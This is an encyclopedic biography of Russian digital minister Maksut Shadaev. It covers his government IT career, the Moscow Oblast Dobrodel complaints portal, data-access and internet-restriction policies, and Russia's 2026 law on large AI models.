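# Maksut Shadaev: career in Russian government IT and role in AI policy

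## Education, federal posts and the Moscow Oblast government, 1999–2018

Maksut Shadaev (born in Moscow in 1979; also spelled Shadayev in English) has been Russia's Minister of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media since January 2020. His ministry, called Mintsifry in Russian, makes federal policy on information technology, telecoms, the post and the media. It allocates radio frequencies and telephone numbers, organises the centres that certify electronic signatures, and funds media projects that the state considers socially important. Roskomnadzor, the agency that supervises the media and the internet, reports to the ministry. The minister sits in the federal cabinet under the prime minister.

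Shadaev worked at the ministry under two of its earlier names. It was the Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications from 2004 to 2008. In May 2008 a Ministry of Communications and Mass Media replaced it, with a new minister and a wider remit, and in 2018 this became the Ministry of Digital Development. The Russian short form changed from Minkomsvyaz to Mintsifry only in 2020.

### From Arrava to the State Duma

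Shadaev began his career in IT companies, where he worked from 1999 to 2004, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Shadayev for Russian digital development minister* (2024). One of them was Arrava, an internet consultancy set up by former executives of the oil company Yukos, with a registered address in San Mateo, California. Its founder was Ilya Ponomarev, who later became an opposition member of the Russian parliament. Shadaev worked there in 2000 and 2001. In October 2000, when he was 20, his title was director of internet strategy.

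Shadaev received his degree in sociology in 2004, five years after he started working. He studied at Moscow State Social University, which belonged to the labour ministry and was renamed the Russian State Social University that year. Interfax uses the old name, and other biographies use the new one.

That same year he went into government as an adviser to Leonid Reiman, the minister of information technologies and communications. In February 2006, aged 26, he became director of a department in Reiman's ministry, responsible for state programmes, infrastructure development and the use of "limited resources", the radio frequencies and telephone numbers that the state rations. In 2007, while still minister and department director, Reiman and he joined the board of Rosinfocominvest, a venture fund that belonged to the federal property agency. The ministry had lobbied for the fund's creation.

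Shadaev stayed on after Reiman left, and when the new ministry opened in May 2008 under Igor Shchyogolev, he took charge of its department for IT policy and "informatisation", the official word for bringing computers into the work of the state. That autumn he moved to the Kremlin as an assistant to Sergey Naryshkin, President Dmitry Medvedev's chief of staff. Shadaev organised the work of the presidential council on the information society and oversaw the project to introduce biometric passports. It is hard to say how much of the passport project was his own work, since an assistant at that level coordinates what ministries and contractors build. He received the Order of Honour in November 2010.

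Naryshkin became speaker of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, at the end of 2011, and Shadaev followed him there in 2012 as an adviser to carry out the "Electronic Parliament" project, which was meant to digitize the chamber's work. By the time he took a regional post, Shadaev had spent about ten years in federal posts, more than half of them working with Naryshkin.

### Minister in Moscow Oblast

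On 11 February 2014 Shadaev became minister of public administration, information technologies and communications in Moscow Oblast, under Governor Andrei Vorobyov. The oblast surrounds the city of Moscow but has its own governor and government. On 29 September 2016 he also became a deputy chairman of the regional government.

The region already had an online portal for public services before Shadaev's appointment. *Раньше стояли в очередях, теперь ждут ответа от бота* (Morozova, 2026) dates it to October 2012. The idea of a public channel for grievances also predated his appointment and came from the governor, Vorobyov. *Moscow Region Officials to Get Social Network* (The Moscow Times, 2013) reported in February 2013 that Vorobyov wanted an online platform covering every municipality, where residents could raise problems and suggest improvements. He argued that one person could hardly monitor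 a whole region, so residents would have to help.

The region had a working example in the neighboring city of Moscow, whose complaints portal, Nash Gorod ("Our City"), is about four years older than the region's. Nash Gorod has been running for 15 years, according to mskagency.ru's *Сергунина*, a 2026 item quoting deputy mayor Natalya Sergunina.

The region's version, Dobrodel (roughly "doer of good"), opened on 1 October 2015, some twenty months after Shadaev arrived. *Жалуемся правильно* (Kasatkin, 2026) gives this date, citing the regional ministry that Shadaev used to run. The portal is now officially called "Solving Problems Together", but the old name is still used. It is the best-documented product of his four and a half years in the region, though he shares the credit for it. The governor had announced the aim, Moscow had shown that such a portal could work, and Shadaev's ministry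 had to make one work across dozens of municipalities.

### How Dobrodel handles a complaint

The fullest description of the procedure is in *Центр управления регионом* (Okudzhava, 2024), an article by a doctoral student at Moscow State University who gave a regional-government email address. It describes the system as run by the region's control centre, which opened in 2019, after Shadaev had left, so some of the rules below may not have applied in his time.

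A resident logs in with the national digital identity also used for federal online services, then picks a category and describes the problem. Okudzhava says the compulsory login ended fake complaints altogether, because officials can now check each one. It also means that nobody can complain anonymously. For years residents had to search through long lists to find the right category. Nekrasov (2026) reported in *«Добродел» обновили* that an October 2026 update let them choose on a map instead. The portal rejects messages that fall outside its rules. Kasatkin wrote that the regional ministry's remedy is a button that forwards such a message to the right agency as a formal appeal under federal law.

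Complaints reach the control centre through Dobrodel, the governor's hotline, dispatchers, social media and letters. Staff sort them by subject, such as housing and utilities, health, education, or roads and transport. A moderator then has at most 24 hours to decide who must fix the problem. Okudzhava gives the example of an overflowing rubbish site. Such a complaint used to pass from office to office and could take more than a week. It now goes straight to whoever has to clear the site, and the rubbish is gone in a day or two.

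Deadlines run from three hours to eight days, depending on the problem, while the 2006 federal law on citizens' appeals allows 30 days. The shorter limit was not unusual for the area, since Nash Gorod promises an answer within eight working days. When the responsible body reports the job done, the resident either marks the complaint as resolved or sends it back for more work. The resident's review is the most important part of the design, because under the ordinary appeals procedure an agency can close a case by sending a letter.

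The complaints are also used to assess officials. The control centre draws a "heat map" of trouble spots and tracks how each problem develops. Complaints from groups of residents go to the heads of the agencies concerned, and regional ministers must treat them as a priority. In 2021 the region assessed how well staff were handling complaints. Konstantin Istomin, a senior manager at Dialog Regions, which works with such centres across the country, has said that their data are used in personnel decisions as well as development plans.

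Alongside its list of current problems, the centre compiles a list of the municipalities with the greatest potential for protest. Okudzhava mentions this in passing, as a routine product of the analysis. A governor can therefore use the portal politically, to spot discontent early, as well as to get things repaired.

### Usage and criticism

Over five and a half years, residents sent 4.5 million messages through Dobrodel and confirmed that 3 million problems had been solved. Okudzhava took both figures from an unpublished report that the regional minister, Nadezhda Kurtyanik, gave to her government in December 2022. It is unclear whether the period ran from the launch to spring 2021 or from mid-2017, almost two years after the launch, to the date of the report. Either way, residents sent about 2,200 messages a day and confirmed a fix for two in three. Some of the remaining third may also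 have been solved, since some people never return to the site to give a verdict.

By October 2026 the portal had passed 5.6 million users, according to Kasatkin. That is more than twice the 2.6 million that mskagency.ru reported for Nash Gorod, even though the city has a considerably larger population than the region. The gap more likely reflects a difference in how the two governments count users than more complaints from people in the region, because Nash Gorod has processed almost 14.5 million requests in 15 years, a yearly average somewhat above Dobrodel's. Dobrodel also hosts public votes and a scheme in which residents help choose how to spend local budgets, and someone who came once to vote may well count as a user.

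Almost all of these numbers come from the governments that run the portals, and some of the claims based on them are weak. According to Kurtyanik's report, trust in the governor rose by 26% in 2020, which Okudzhava credits to decisions that regional leaders made after analysing complaints. She gives no polling method, and other events that year could also have affected trust. She also writes that tools such as the region's online school gradebook cut the number of failing pupils from 12,700 to 6,100 in 2022, but she doesn't compare the region with any other. Her figures for volume are more useful than her causal explanations.

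Her criticism deserves more weight because an author with a regional-government address had little to gain from it. She found that residents who want a repair often get a standard reply instead. She quotes a bus company's March 2023 letter to a passenger who had complained about a route into Moscow. The company answered that its vehicles met all the standards, that buses ran every 10 to 15 minutes without cancellations, and that traffic caused any crowds at the stops. It added that it had reminded its drivers to keep to the timetable.

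Okudzhava's explanation is that staff in a municipal control centre have no power over a regional bus contract. They are supposed to pass the complaint to the regional transport ministry, which can penalise the operator. If they forward the company's letter instead, the resident's problem remains unsolved. A short deadline may encourage this, because improving the bus service takes months, while a letter takes an hour. She also cites P. A. Kozlov, who found that staff in such centres handle complaints on top of their regular duties, and that a further check by a regional moderator slows the answers and sometimes introduces mistakes.

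This suggests that Dobrodel works best on problems with one clearly responsible party and a visible fix, such as a missed rubbish collection or a pothole. It helps much less with complaints about how a service is run, where responsibility is split and the resident cannot photograph the result.

### Kiriyenko, departure and the spread of the model

The business newspaper Kommersant reported that from May 2017, when he was running the region's IT, Shadaev was also an unpaid adviser to Sergey Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff of the presidential administration, who is responsible for domestic politics. He advised on how regional authorities across Russia conducted themselves on social media. If the report is right, he did this while also running a system for answering complaints from the public.

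The regional government resigned in September 2018, and Governor Vorobyov left Shadaev out of the new cabinet announced on 14 September. Shadaev stayed on as an unpaid adviser to the governor and within two weeks had a senior job at Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company.

Dobrodel became one of the main data sources for the control centre that the region opened in its government headquarters in 2019, after Shadaev had left. Okudzhava recounts that Vladimir Putin visited the centre, praised it and said that every region should copy it. *МЦУР Одинцовского городского округа* (2022), a presentation by the Odintsovo district administration, quotes him calling such centres an integral part of the regions' digital transformation. The governor announced the first local branches that same year, in Odintsovo, Reutov, Krasnogorsk and Solnechnogorsk. By 2023 there were 58 branches, and the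 regional centre was using AI in eight areas, from health care to construction, and planned ten more pilot projects before the end of the year.

Other regions set up control centres, though officials disagreed about how closely to follow the original. A. Kurmanov, who advised Shadaev's old ministry in 2019 and 2020, wanted standard methods so that the same problem would be handled the same way everywhere. Istomin thought each governor should decide what the centre was for.

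A case from Orenburg, on the border with Kazakhstan, gives an idea of what spread from Moscow Oblast to other regions. RIA56's *От жалобы до результата* reported in July 2026 that residents of one neighbourhood had complained about storm drains choked with silt, rubbish and weeds. The regional control centre contacted the city administration about the complaint, and the administration began clearing the drains. The routing is much the same as in Moscow Oblast, but the Orenburg residents had complained through Gosuslugi, the federal government's services portal.

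## Rostelecom, the 2020 appointment and the record as minister

### From contractor to customer

Rostelecom appointed Shadaev vice president for digital platforms on 26 September 2018. In February 2019 he also became general director of RT Labs, the Rostelecom subsidiary that develops e-government systems. He held both jobs until January 2020.

RT Labs runs the Gosuslugi portal and ESIA, the national login system that Dobrodel also uses. In *‘State Services R Us’*, an article for the exiled Russian news site Meduza, Pertsev and Reiter (2023) described Rostelecom as the Ministry of Digital Development's largest contractor for data systems. The ministry ordered the systems and paid for them with federal money, and Rostelecom built and maintained them.

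When Shadaev moved to the ministry, he became the customer of the company he had just left. He knew its systems and their weaknesses, which helped, but he also had to judge prices, deadlines and faults that dated partly from his own time in charge. In 2024 the federal property agency held 38.2% of Rostelecom's ordinary shares, according to Interfax's *Russian Digital Development Minister Shadayev elected as Rostelecom deputy board chairman* (2024), and two state-controlled institutions, the bank VTB and the development corporation VEB.RF, held another 11.8% directly. This conflict of interest is less serious than it would be with a private supplier, because much of any overpayment would stay with the state, but it could still put rival software companies at a disadvantage when they compete for the work.

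The ministry's ties to Rostelecom have lasted. Svetlana Karetskaya, once director of project economics at RT Labs, took over the ministry's economic and finance department in August 2020 and oversaw spending on the national digital programme. Mishustin made her a deputy minister in May 2026, as reported in Interfax's *Russian Digital Ministry department head Karetskaya promoted to deputy minister* (2026). Shadaev joined Rostelecom's board in September 2024 and became its deputy chairman, under the former president Dmitry Medvedev. The board had already included a member of the government, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko, who left when Shadaev joined, but Shadaev's appointment gave the minister who buys from Rostelecom a part in supervising its managers.

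### The appointment of January 2020

President Putin appointed Shadaev minister on 21 January 2020, in the first cabinet of the new prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin. Shadaev, then 40, replaced Konstantin Noskov. Mishustin had run the federal tax service and moved much of its work online, so Shadaev's six years of work on public portals suited his approach.

Some of the new minister's work was already under way. According to Polina Bardina's *Цифровая экономика* (2020), a law firm's news digest for January, the ministry and the largest telecoms operators had agreed by 27 January that from 1 March people could use Gosuslugi and all federal and regional government sites without paying for the data. They had also discussed adding Russian search engines, social networks and messengers, but had not yet worked out who would compensate the operators.

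Shadaev soon set out his own goals. He wanted people to spend no more than three hours a year dealing with the authorities. By 2024, he said, everyone should be able to see all the data the state held about them and who had received it. He announced these goals alongside a proposal that attracted far more attention.

### The proposal on police access to data

On 29 January 2020, eight days after his appointment, Shadaev spoke at a meeting of the State Council, which advises the president. According to press reports, he proposed giving law enforcement officers online access to citizens' data without a court order. Bardina's summary lists this data as bank records, government data, and information held by mobile operators and internet services. At the time, law enforcement agencies needed a court order to get it.

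Shadaev put the idea forward as part of a package that also covered health care and digital identity documents, and he said the main purpose was to save people time. That is a weak argument for police access, since people save no time when the police read their bank records, though it makes sense for passport renewal. Online crime was a better argument, because a fraudster can move stolen money long before an investigator gets a court order. The Interior Ministry had just reported a 70% rise in IT-related crime in 2019, with 201,700 offences in the first nine months.

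On the day of Shadaev's appointment, the trade outlet RSpectr reported that a database of Gosuslugi users in Tatarstan had been found publicly accessible. It held about 457 gigabytes of names, phone numbers, and tax and pension insurance numbers. One argument against a single channel to bank, telecoms and government records is that it would be a much more valuable target. Another is that without a judge's review, nobody outside the police would check each request. Shadaev's promise that people could see who had received their data might have been a partial check, but only after the fact and only if it covered the police.

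The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, reacted cautiously, treating the initiative as new and not endorsing it. Shadaev then said that people had misunderstood his position. Pertsev and Reiter make the stronger claim that he denied ever making the suggestion.

Kommersant and Vedomosti, the two main business dailies, both reported on 29 January that Shadaev had proposed opening Russians' data to law enforcement. He may have meant only an electronic channel for requests that a court had already approved, which would have been a modest reform, but it would be odd for both papers to misread him in the same way. His correction also followed the Kremlin's lukewarm response, which suggests a retreat. His ministry's conduct a year later makes the misunderstanding harder to believe.

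### What became of the idea

In February 2021 the press got hold of a ministry draft that would have dropped the court order requirement for part of the same data. It would have amended Article 63 of the communications law, which protects the secrecy of correspondence, so that the article no longer covered a phone's location or billing records. ICT.Moscow's *The Ministry of Digital Development proposed not to consider the geolocation* (2021) adds that the agencies would have obtained the data on request. The draft did not cover bank records. Deputy minister Oleg Ivanov publicly defended the draft, and the ministry said it was following the president's instructions.

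Ivanov's argument was about missing people, for whom hours can matter. Lawmakers had made the same argument for a similar bill in 2018. According to their figures, reported in Meduza's *Every hour counts!* (2021), about 120,000 people disappear in Russia each year, and about 90% of them have a mobile phone with them, which typically stays on for the first two or three days of a search.

Critics said the draft was poorly suited to this purpose. If a child was missing and the parents consented, the law already let police get the data at once and obtain the court order within 48 hours. Karen Kazaryan of the Internet Research Institute pointed out that the 2018 bill would have let volunteer search groups receive location data if the phone's owner had agreed in advance, and that the ministry's version left this out. He thought the draft would mainly help investigators, who could already get location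 data without much trouble but struggled to use it in case files because the law didn't specify a procedure. Ivan Begtin, an open-data specialist, warned that the police could track thousands of people in real time and sell the information on the black market.

Court figures from 2019 give a partial measure of the protection people would have lost under the draft. Russian courts approved 514,000 of 514,700 requests to lift the confidentiality of calls and correspondence, and 259,600 of 268,000 requests for billing data, or about 97%. Judges turned down 8,400 billing requests that year, though a supporter of the draft could fairly call them mostly a formality. The figures don't show how many requests officers never made because they would have had to justify them to a court.

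The 2018 bill had by then passed its first reading, and Andrei Turchak, a leader of the ruling party, hoped for agreed amendments soon, according to Interfax's *United Russia hopes to promptly draft amendments on disclosure of phone geolocation*. Other agencies also took up the wider idea. In April 2022 a deputy interior minister, Sergei Lebedev, called for specialised police units to get information from banks and telecoms operators in real time, according to Interfax's *Russian Interior Ministry may get access to bank, telecom operators' databanks* (2022). He cited cybercrime, a more convincing reason than saving citizens time.

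Officials were still debating warrantless access to phone data in 2026. In April the prosecutor general, Alexander Gutsan, told the upper house of parliament that such access would "significantly" simplify police work but must not lead to violations of constitutional rights (Meduza, *Russia’s prosecutor general says warrantless access to phone data would aid law*, 2026). In the same remarks, he called for further study before the security services got access to a central database of phone identifiers, which Shadaev's ministry had proposed the previous September in a package of anti-fraud bills.

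The ministry has also widened the data available to the security services by other means. Meduza's *Russia’s digital ministry expands the list of user data* (2026) describes a ministry order on SORM, the system the security services use to query telecoms operators. The order requires operators to make passport details, addresses and taxpayer numbers searchable, among other data. In November 2023 Shadaev presented a plan to bring city surveillance cameras onto one platform. Meduza's *Russian ministry proposes five-million-camera unified surveillance system* (2023) reports that the platform would include cameras at the entrances to apartment blocks, paid for from the buildings' repair funds. Whether or not the 2020 episode was a misunderstanding, it did not mark a lasting change of direction.

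### State services and Russian software

Gosuslugi grew during the pandemic, when Shadaev championed a companion app, Gosuslugi Stop Coronavirus, for checking QR codes. In April 2023, a new conscription law allowed the authorities to send draft summonses through Gosuslugi and required a single digital register of all men liable for military service.

The register illustrates how responsibility is divided around Shadaev. The Defence Ministry wanted it, and a government source told Pertsev and Reiter that Mishustin and Chernyshenko had promised the generals it could be done. The same source put the likely budget at tens of billions of roubles. Government insiders expected RT Labs to build the register. The FSB, the domestic security service, supervised the work. A telecoms insider called the deadlines unrealistic and predicted that the Ministry of Digital Development and Rostelecom would be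 blamed for any delay. Shadaev was cautious in public, saying the system would be ready for the autumn 2023 draft at the earliest.

He also told a data forum, "Our goal is to stop storing any data on Gosuslugi by 2026", as quoted in PLUSworld's *Ministry of Digital Development may give up storing data* (2025). A portal that only fetched records from other agencies would be a less attractive target for thieves, though the agencies would hold as much data as before.

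The policy of replacing foreign software predated his appointment, and other bodies were also involved. In January 2020 the competition authority was planning to require Russian apps on new smartphones from that July, and on tablets, computers and televisions by 2023. The economy ministry wanted 2.1 billion roubles for a Russian equivalent of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, in case sanctions cut off Russia's access.

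Shadaev's ministry decides which software products count as Russian through an official register. On 12 November 2026 he said the ministry would place no limits on products written with generative AI. More than 90% of Russian software companies already use such tools, according to CNews (2026), an IT news site, but the expected surge in applications to the register had not arrived. The decision is practical, since a ban would have been very hard to enforce, but it means a product can qualify as Russian even if a foreign AI model wrote much of its code.

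### The white list and internet restrictions

The "white list" consists of sites and apps that stay reachable when the authorities restrict mobile internet in a region on security grounds. It now has about 900 entries, including Gosuslugi, Yandex, the marketplaces Avito and Ozon, and the national instant-payment system. According to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026), the ministry compiles the list from popular Russian sites and proposals from federal and regional authorities, and clears the entries with the security agencies.

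Shadaev said on 12 November 2026 that technical limits on operators' networks restricted the size of the list, and that it was close to the maximum. He told the audience that the ministry used "a very simple criterion", the number of daily users, according to mskagency.ru's *Глава Минцифры* (2026). But the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported him as saying that practical importance also counted, giving the example of services that run charging stations for electric cars. With few places left, the choice matters a great deal to businesses. A small online shop outside the list loses its mobile customers during every shutdown, which makes it harder to attract the daily users it needs to qualify.

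Some regions have suggested public Wi-Fi as a substitute during shutdowns. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Opens Door to Widespread Digital Surveillance* notes that users must identify themselves with a phone number or a Gosuslugi account to connect, so they give up their anonymity.

The white list softens a shutdown policy that Shadaev did not make alone. In January 2026 the Duma gave a first reading to a government-backed bill that would let the FSB order operators to suspend their services, according to CPJ's *Russia’s State Duma advances bill allowing FSB to shut down internet* (2026). Shadaev had a more direct role in restricting VPNs, which people use to reach blocked sites through servers abroad. He reportedly asked mobile operators to charge customers extra, from 1 May 2026, for using more than 15 gigabytes of international traffic a month, and told companies such as Yandex and Wildberries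 to restrict access for users with a VPN switched on. He acknowledged "a storm of emotions" over the plans and called them a "difficult compromise", according to The Moscow Times' *Digital Ministry Declares War on VPNs* (2026).

He also defended the slowing of the messenger Telegram that February. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, accused the company of failing to fight fraud and protect personal data, whereas Shadaev said that foreign intelligence could read the Russian military's messages there. The Moscow Times' *Foreign Intelligence Can Access Russian Military’s Telegram Correspondence, Official Claims* (2026) also quotes him saying that soldiers could keep using it for now. That is hard to understand if foreign intelligence could read their messages, but the army probably still depended on Telegram.

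### Reappointment and sanctions

Putin reappointed Shadaev on 14 May 2024, the day the Duma approved him for Mishustin's second cabinet. Industry representatives generally welcomed the decision and spoke well of his first term.

By then most Western governments had sanctioned him. Ukraine did so first, on 9 June 2022, and Canada followed in July with a list of "Russian disinformation agents". The European Union added him on 16 December 2022 for supporting and implementing policies that undermine Ukraine's territorial integrity, sovereignty and independence. It said that under his leadership the ministry had worked to extend Russian digital and telecoms services into Crimea and the occupied regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, and had helped with mobilisation for the war. The mobilisation allegation predates the conscription register by several months. The United States sanctioned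 him in February 2023, and War & Sanctions' *SHADAEV Maksut Igorevich*, an entry in a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence, also lists sanctions by Britain, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

Shadaev kept his post in October 2026, when Putin replaced the transport minister and four deputy prime ministers, including Dmitry Grigorenko, who was responsible for digital policy. Vesti's *Шадаев поблагодарил Григоренко за совместную работу* (2026) quotes Shadaev thanking Grigorenko for his willingness to go into detail and settle disagreements. CNews's *Российские ИТ и телеком вернулись к прежнему куратору в Правительстве* (2026) reports that responsibility for IT and telecoms then passed to Chernyshenko, who had held it before Grigorenko. Shadaev was still minister in November, when he gave CNews a public interview that began with AI.

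## The ministry's AI powers and the law of July 2026

### Who was responsible for AI

When Shadaev became minister in January 2020, no single ministry was in charge of AI, and none would be for years. The Ministry of Economic Development did much of the work, supervising the roadmaps for new digital technologies and helping write the official concept for regulating AI and robotics. The science ministry handled educational standards. The FSB and FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control, dealt with AI in critical information infrastructure, the computer systems in fields such as energy, banking, transport and health that Russian law puts under special security rules. SecurityLab's *Минцифры готовят роль главного регулятора ИИ в России* (2026), which retells a report by the business outlet RBC, describes Shadaev's ministry as a coordinator. Other agencies had to send it their drafts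 on AI, but only as a technical step.

The Ministry of Digital Development's role in AI grew slowly. In 2022 the government made it responsible for AI as a "high-technology direction", but did not give it the power to write rules for the industry. In 2024 it took over the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", a spending programme, from the Ministry of Economic Development. That handover was probably incomplete, because RBC's source said in July 2026 that much of the economy ministry's AI work had moved to the digital ministry only a few months earlier.

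On 3 July 2026 a draft government resolution appeared that would have put the ministry in charge of the whole field of AI. It listed 20 new functions, from grants and tax relief for developers to data centres, educational standards and access to state data for training. The ministry would have written rules for the AI market and approved other agencies' AI documents. The accompanying papers estimated that regulation could affect almost 28,000 companies and cost them between 300 million and 3 billion roubles over six years, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast. The ministry's official reason was to create a common approach to AI in public administration (Samusenko, 2026, *Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта*). The ministry had written the draft itself, CNews reported, and argued that the lack of systematic rules was holding the technology back.

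The resolution was due to take effect on 1 September. According to Kommersant, the cabinet put it on the agenda for 3 November, and by 10 November the government had adopted it as Resolution No. 1461. The new powers are narrower than those in the July draft. According to ComNews's *Минцифры получило новые полномочия в сфере ИИ* (2026), they concern large foundation models, which are general-purpose AI programs with at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). The ministry analyses how these models are developing, proposes changes to the law on them, advises state and local authorities on using them, and works out incentives for developers. Vyacheslav Degtyarev of the IT company K2 NeuroTech told ComNews that the resolution places no new requirements on business and starts no funding programme.

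This makes the ministry the lead agency for large models, a narrower role than the one proposed in the July draft, which was main AI regulator. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) overstates the ministry's role by calling it the "sole regulator", because the law of July 2026 divides powers among the president, the cabinet, federal agencies, state corporations and the central bank.

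### From the March draft to the July vote

The office of Dmitry Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister, announced the law before the ministry published any text. Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026) reported on 6 February that his office had promised a "flexible" approach. The rules would focus on health care, education, the courts and public safety, where AI mistakes could do the most harm. Other businesses would face no new obligations unless they ran critical infrastructure. The office also wanted to reconcile the AI initiatives then circulating, some of which contradicted each other.

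The ministry's draft of March 2026 was stricter than this suggested. www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law on sovereign AI* describes three categories of model: sovereign, national and trusted. The draft required sovereign and national models to come entirely from Russian citizens and companies and to use data from Russian sources. Trusted models would have gone into a register for state systems and critical infrastructure. The draft would also have limited foreign models in medicine, public administration and critical infrastructure. It required all AI-generated content to carry a label readable by people and machines, and large social networks to label or delete anything without one. Developers would have had to exclude discriminatory algorithms, and operators would have had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI.

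Much of this followed the February announcement, which had mentioned labelling, liability for errors and harsher treatment of crimes committed with AI. The duties on social networks are harder to reconcile with that announcement, since they would have been a new burden on ordinary businesses.

Companies objected most to the rules on data and staff. They said there was too little Russian-language data to train a good model, and that Russia had no fully sovereign models because developers relied on foreign components and open datasets. By 21 May the government had dropped both requirements, so developers could use any available data and employ foreigners. Soluyanov (2026), in *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the May revision kept the trusted category for government systems and critical infrastructure. Foreign systems could also qualify as trusted if they met the information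 security requirements, which was a considerable retreat from March.

The bill that went to a government commission on 22 June no longer covered the whole AI market. *Отборная модель* (Kodachigov, 2026), in the newspaper Izvestia, reported that it focused on large language models in the state sector and would not ban foreign ones. Business FM's *Российский законопроект об ИИ сместил фокус на фундаментальные языковые модели* (2026) noted that the labelling rules had also changed significantly.

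Some of the pressure for these cuts came from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, an advisory body on civil law, which had found that parts of the original bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The law firm Denuo's analysis, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attributes four deletions to these findings: the ban on cross-border AI services, the trusted category, the provisions on liability, and the rules on copyright in works made by AI.

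The council's objections explain the last two deletions better than the first two, because liability and copyright belong to the Civil Code. Companies that built products on foreign models had a more direct reason to oppose a cross-border ban, and they had already won concessions in May.

The government then submitted the bill to the Duma at the end of June, and the Duma passed it on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation".

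### What the law regulates

Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, describe a 13-article framework that defines AI in general but regulates only large foundation models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a program counts as one only if it is meant to perform intellectual tasks at or above a human level, learns from data, serves as a basis for other software, suits many different tasks and has at least 1 billion parameters.

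The size threshold excludes few chatbots. Denuo points out that businesses typically use models with 3 billion parameters or more, and Yandex has used a Chinese model with 235 billion. The versatility requirement matters more, because it excludes specialised tools such as image recognition and recommendation systems. The law would not cover facial-recognition camera networks or programs that only analyse X-rays, although Grigorenko's office had named public safety and health care among the fields most in need of rules.

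To count as sovereign or national, a model must have a Russian developer, meaning a company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality controls more than half the votes. A foreign partner can therefore hold a large minority stake. The data centres that answer users' requests and store their data must be in Russia and belong to Russian companies. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and the law lets the government decide how to check this. An examiner would probably struggle to certify a chatbot's values reliably, since its answers change with the wording of the question.

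The two statuses differ in how much foreign technology they allow. For a sovereign model, the Russian company must control every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the coefficients from which training began. A national model can contain foreign components, even a large foundation model such as China's Qwen or DeepSeek, if they have an open-source licence and the Russian developer determines the model's essential characteristics. Most existing Russian models build on Qwen, so few would qualify for support under the law without this second category.

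Developers with either status can receive state support and data from certain government systems. They can also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent, provided they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without a paywall or other technical barrier. The law does not mention payment, and Denuo assumes that such training will be free. The separate law on personal data still applies to personal data in these sources, so developers need a legal basis to use it. The copyright exception covers only sovereign and national models, which makes it a kind of industrial subsidy at the expense of authors and publishers.

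Labelling is now voluntary for users. A company that offers a large model must let users add a warning to audio and visual material made with it, and sites where people post content must do the same if they have more than 500,000 Russian users a day. This helps honest users disclose their use of AI, but it does little against deepfakes, because someone who wants to deceive people will leave the warning off.

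Companies must tell users who owns the rights to a model's output and on what terms they can use it. After the council's objections, the drafters in effect let contracts and the existing Civil Code determine who owns those rights.

The most far-reaching provision lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer. Foreign models otherwise remain legal, though a company that enters personal data into one may have to report a cross-border transfer to Roskomnadzor.

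Nobody yet knows what breaking the law will cost. It provides for liability in general terms, but sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) found that the authorities had not introduced any specific penalties. The law takes effect in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The general and organisational provisions take effect. |
| 1 March 2027 | The rules on sovereign and national models, copyright, labelling and developers' duties take effect. The government can start reserving fields for domestic models. |
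| 1 September 2032 | The exemption ends for other models already in use on 1 March 2027, which applies only if their data are stored and processed in Russia. |

The exemption lasts five and a half years, a long time in AI. It spares hospitals and agencies an expensive replacement, but it also gives those that prefer a foreign model a reason to install one before March 2027.

### Grigorenko's part and Shadaev's

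Grigorenko presented the law to the public. His office announced it in February, and he explained it in July. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) and *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) both quote him and do not mention Shadaev. Grigorenko said it was important to "mark" Russian AI in order to support it and encourage its use in critical areas. In September he said that countries everywhere were looking for rules that served citizens' interests without holding back technology, as Vedomosti's *Григоренко* (2026) reported.

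Shadaev's ministry wrote the March draft, and as minister he is responsible for it, including the parts that the government later dropped. But the draft is weak evidence of what he personally wanted, because ministries draft laws to a brief from the deputy prime minister above them, and most of the March provisions had a counterpart in Grigorenko's announcement. It is also unclear whether Shadaev resisted the later cuts or welcomed them.

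His own remarks that autumn favoured light regulation. The closest he came to a general statement was at the CNews forum, where he said he would not limit AI-written products in the software register. This is weak evidence of his views on AI regulation as a whole, since a minister could hold that position and still want strict rules for AI in courts or hospitals.

### Incentives and their critics

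The government's case for the law is mostly economic. According to www1.ru, officials feared that too many restrictions would drive companies and specialists out of Russia, which makes up only about 2% of the world market. Prime Minister Mishustin said in October that the law was meant to stimulate the development and adoption of AI (RIA Novosti, *Мишустин рассказал, зачем нужен закон о поддержке ИИ*, 2026). Officials also planned financial support. In September CNews reported a proposal for tax deductions of up to 20 billion roubles per company, and in October Kommersant reported that the ministry was planning cheap loans and grants for pilot projects worth up to 10 billion roubles a year.

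This reasoning is sound for the commercial market, where a ban on foreign models would have hurt the Russian companies that build on them. But in the state sector, the contrast between incentives and bans is weaker than the government suggests, because it can exclude foreign models from a field by decree at any time after March 2027.

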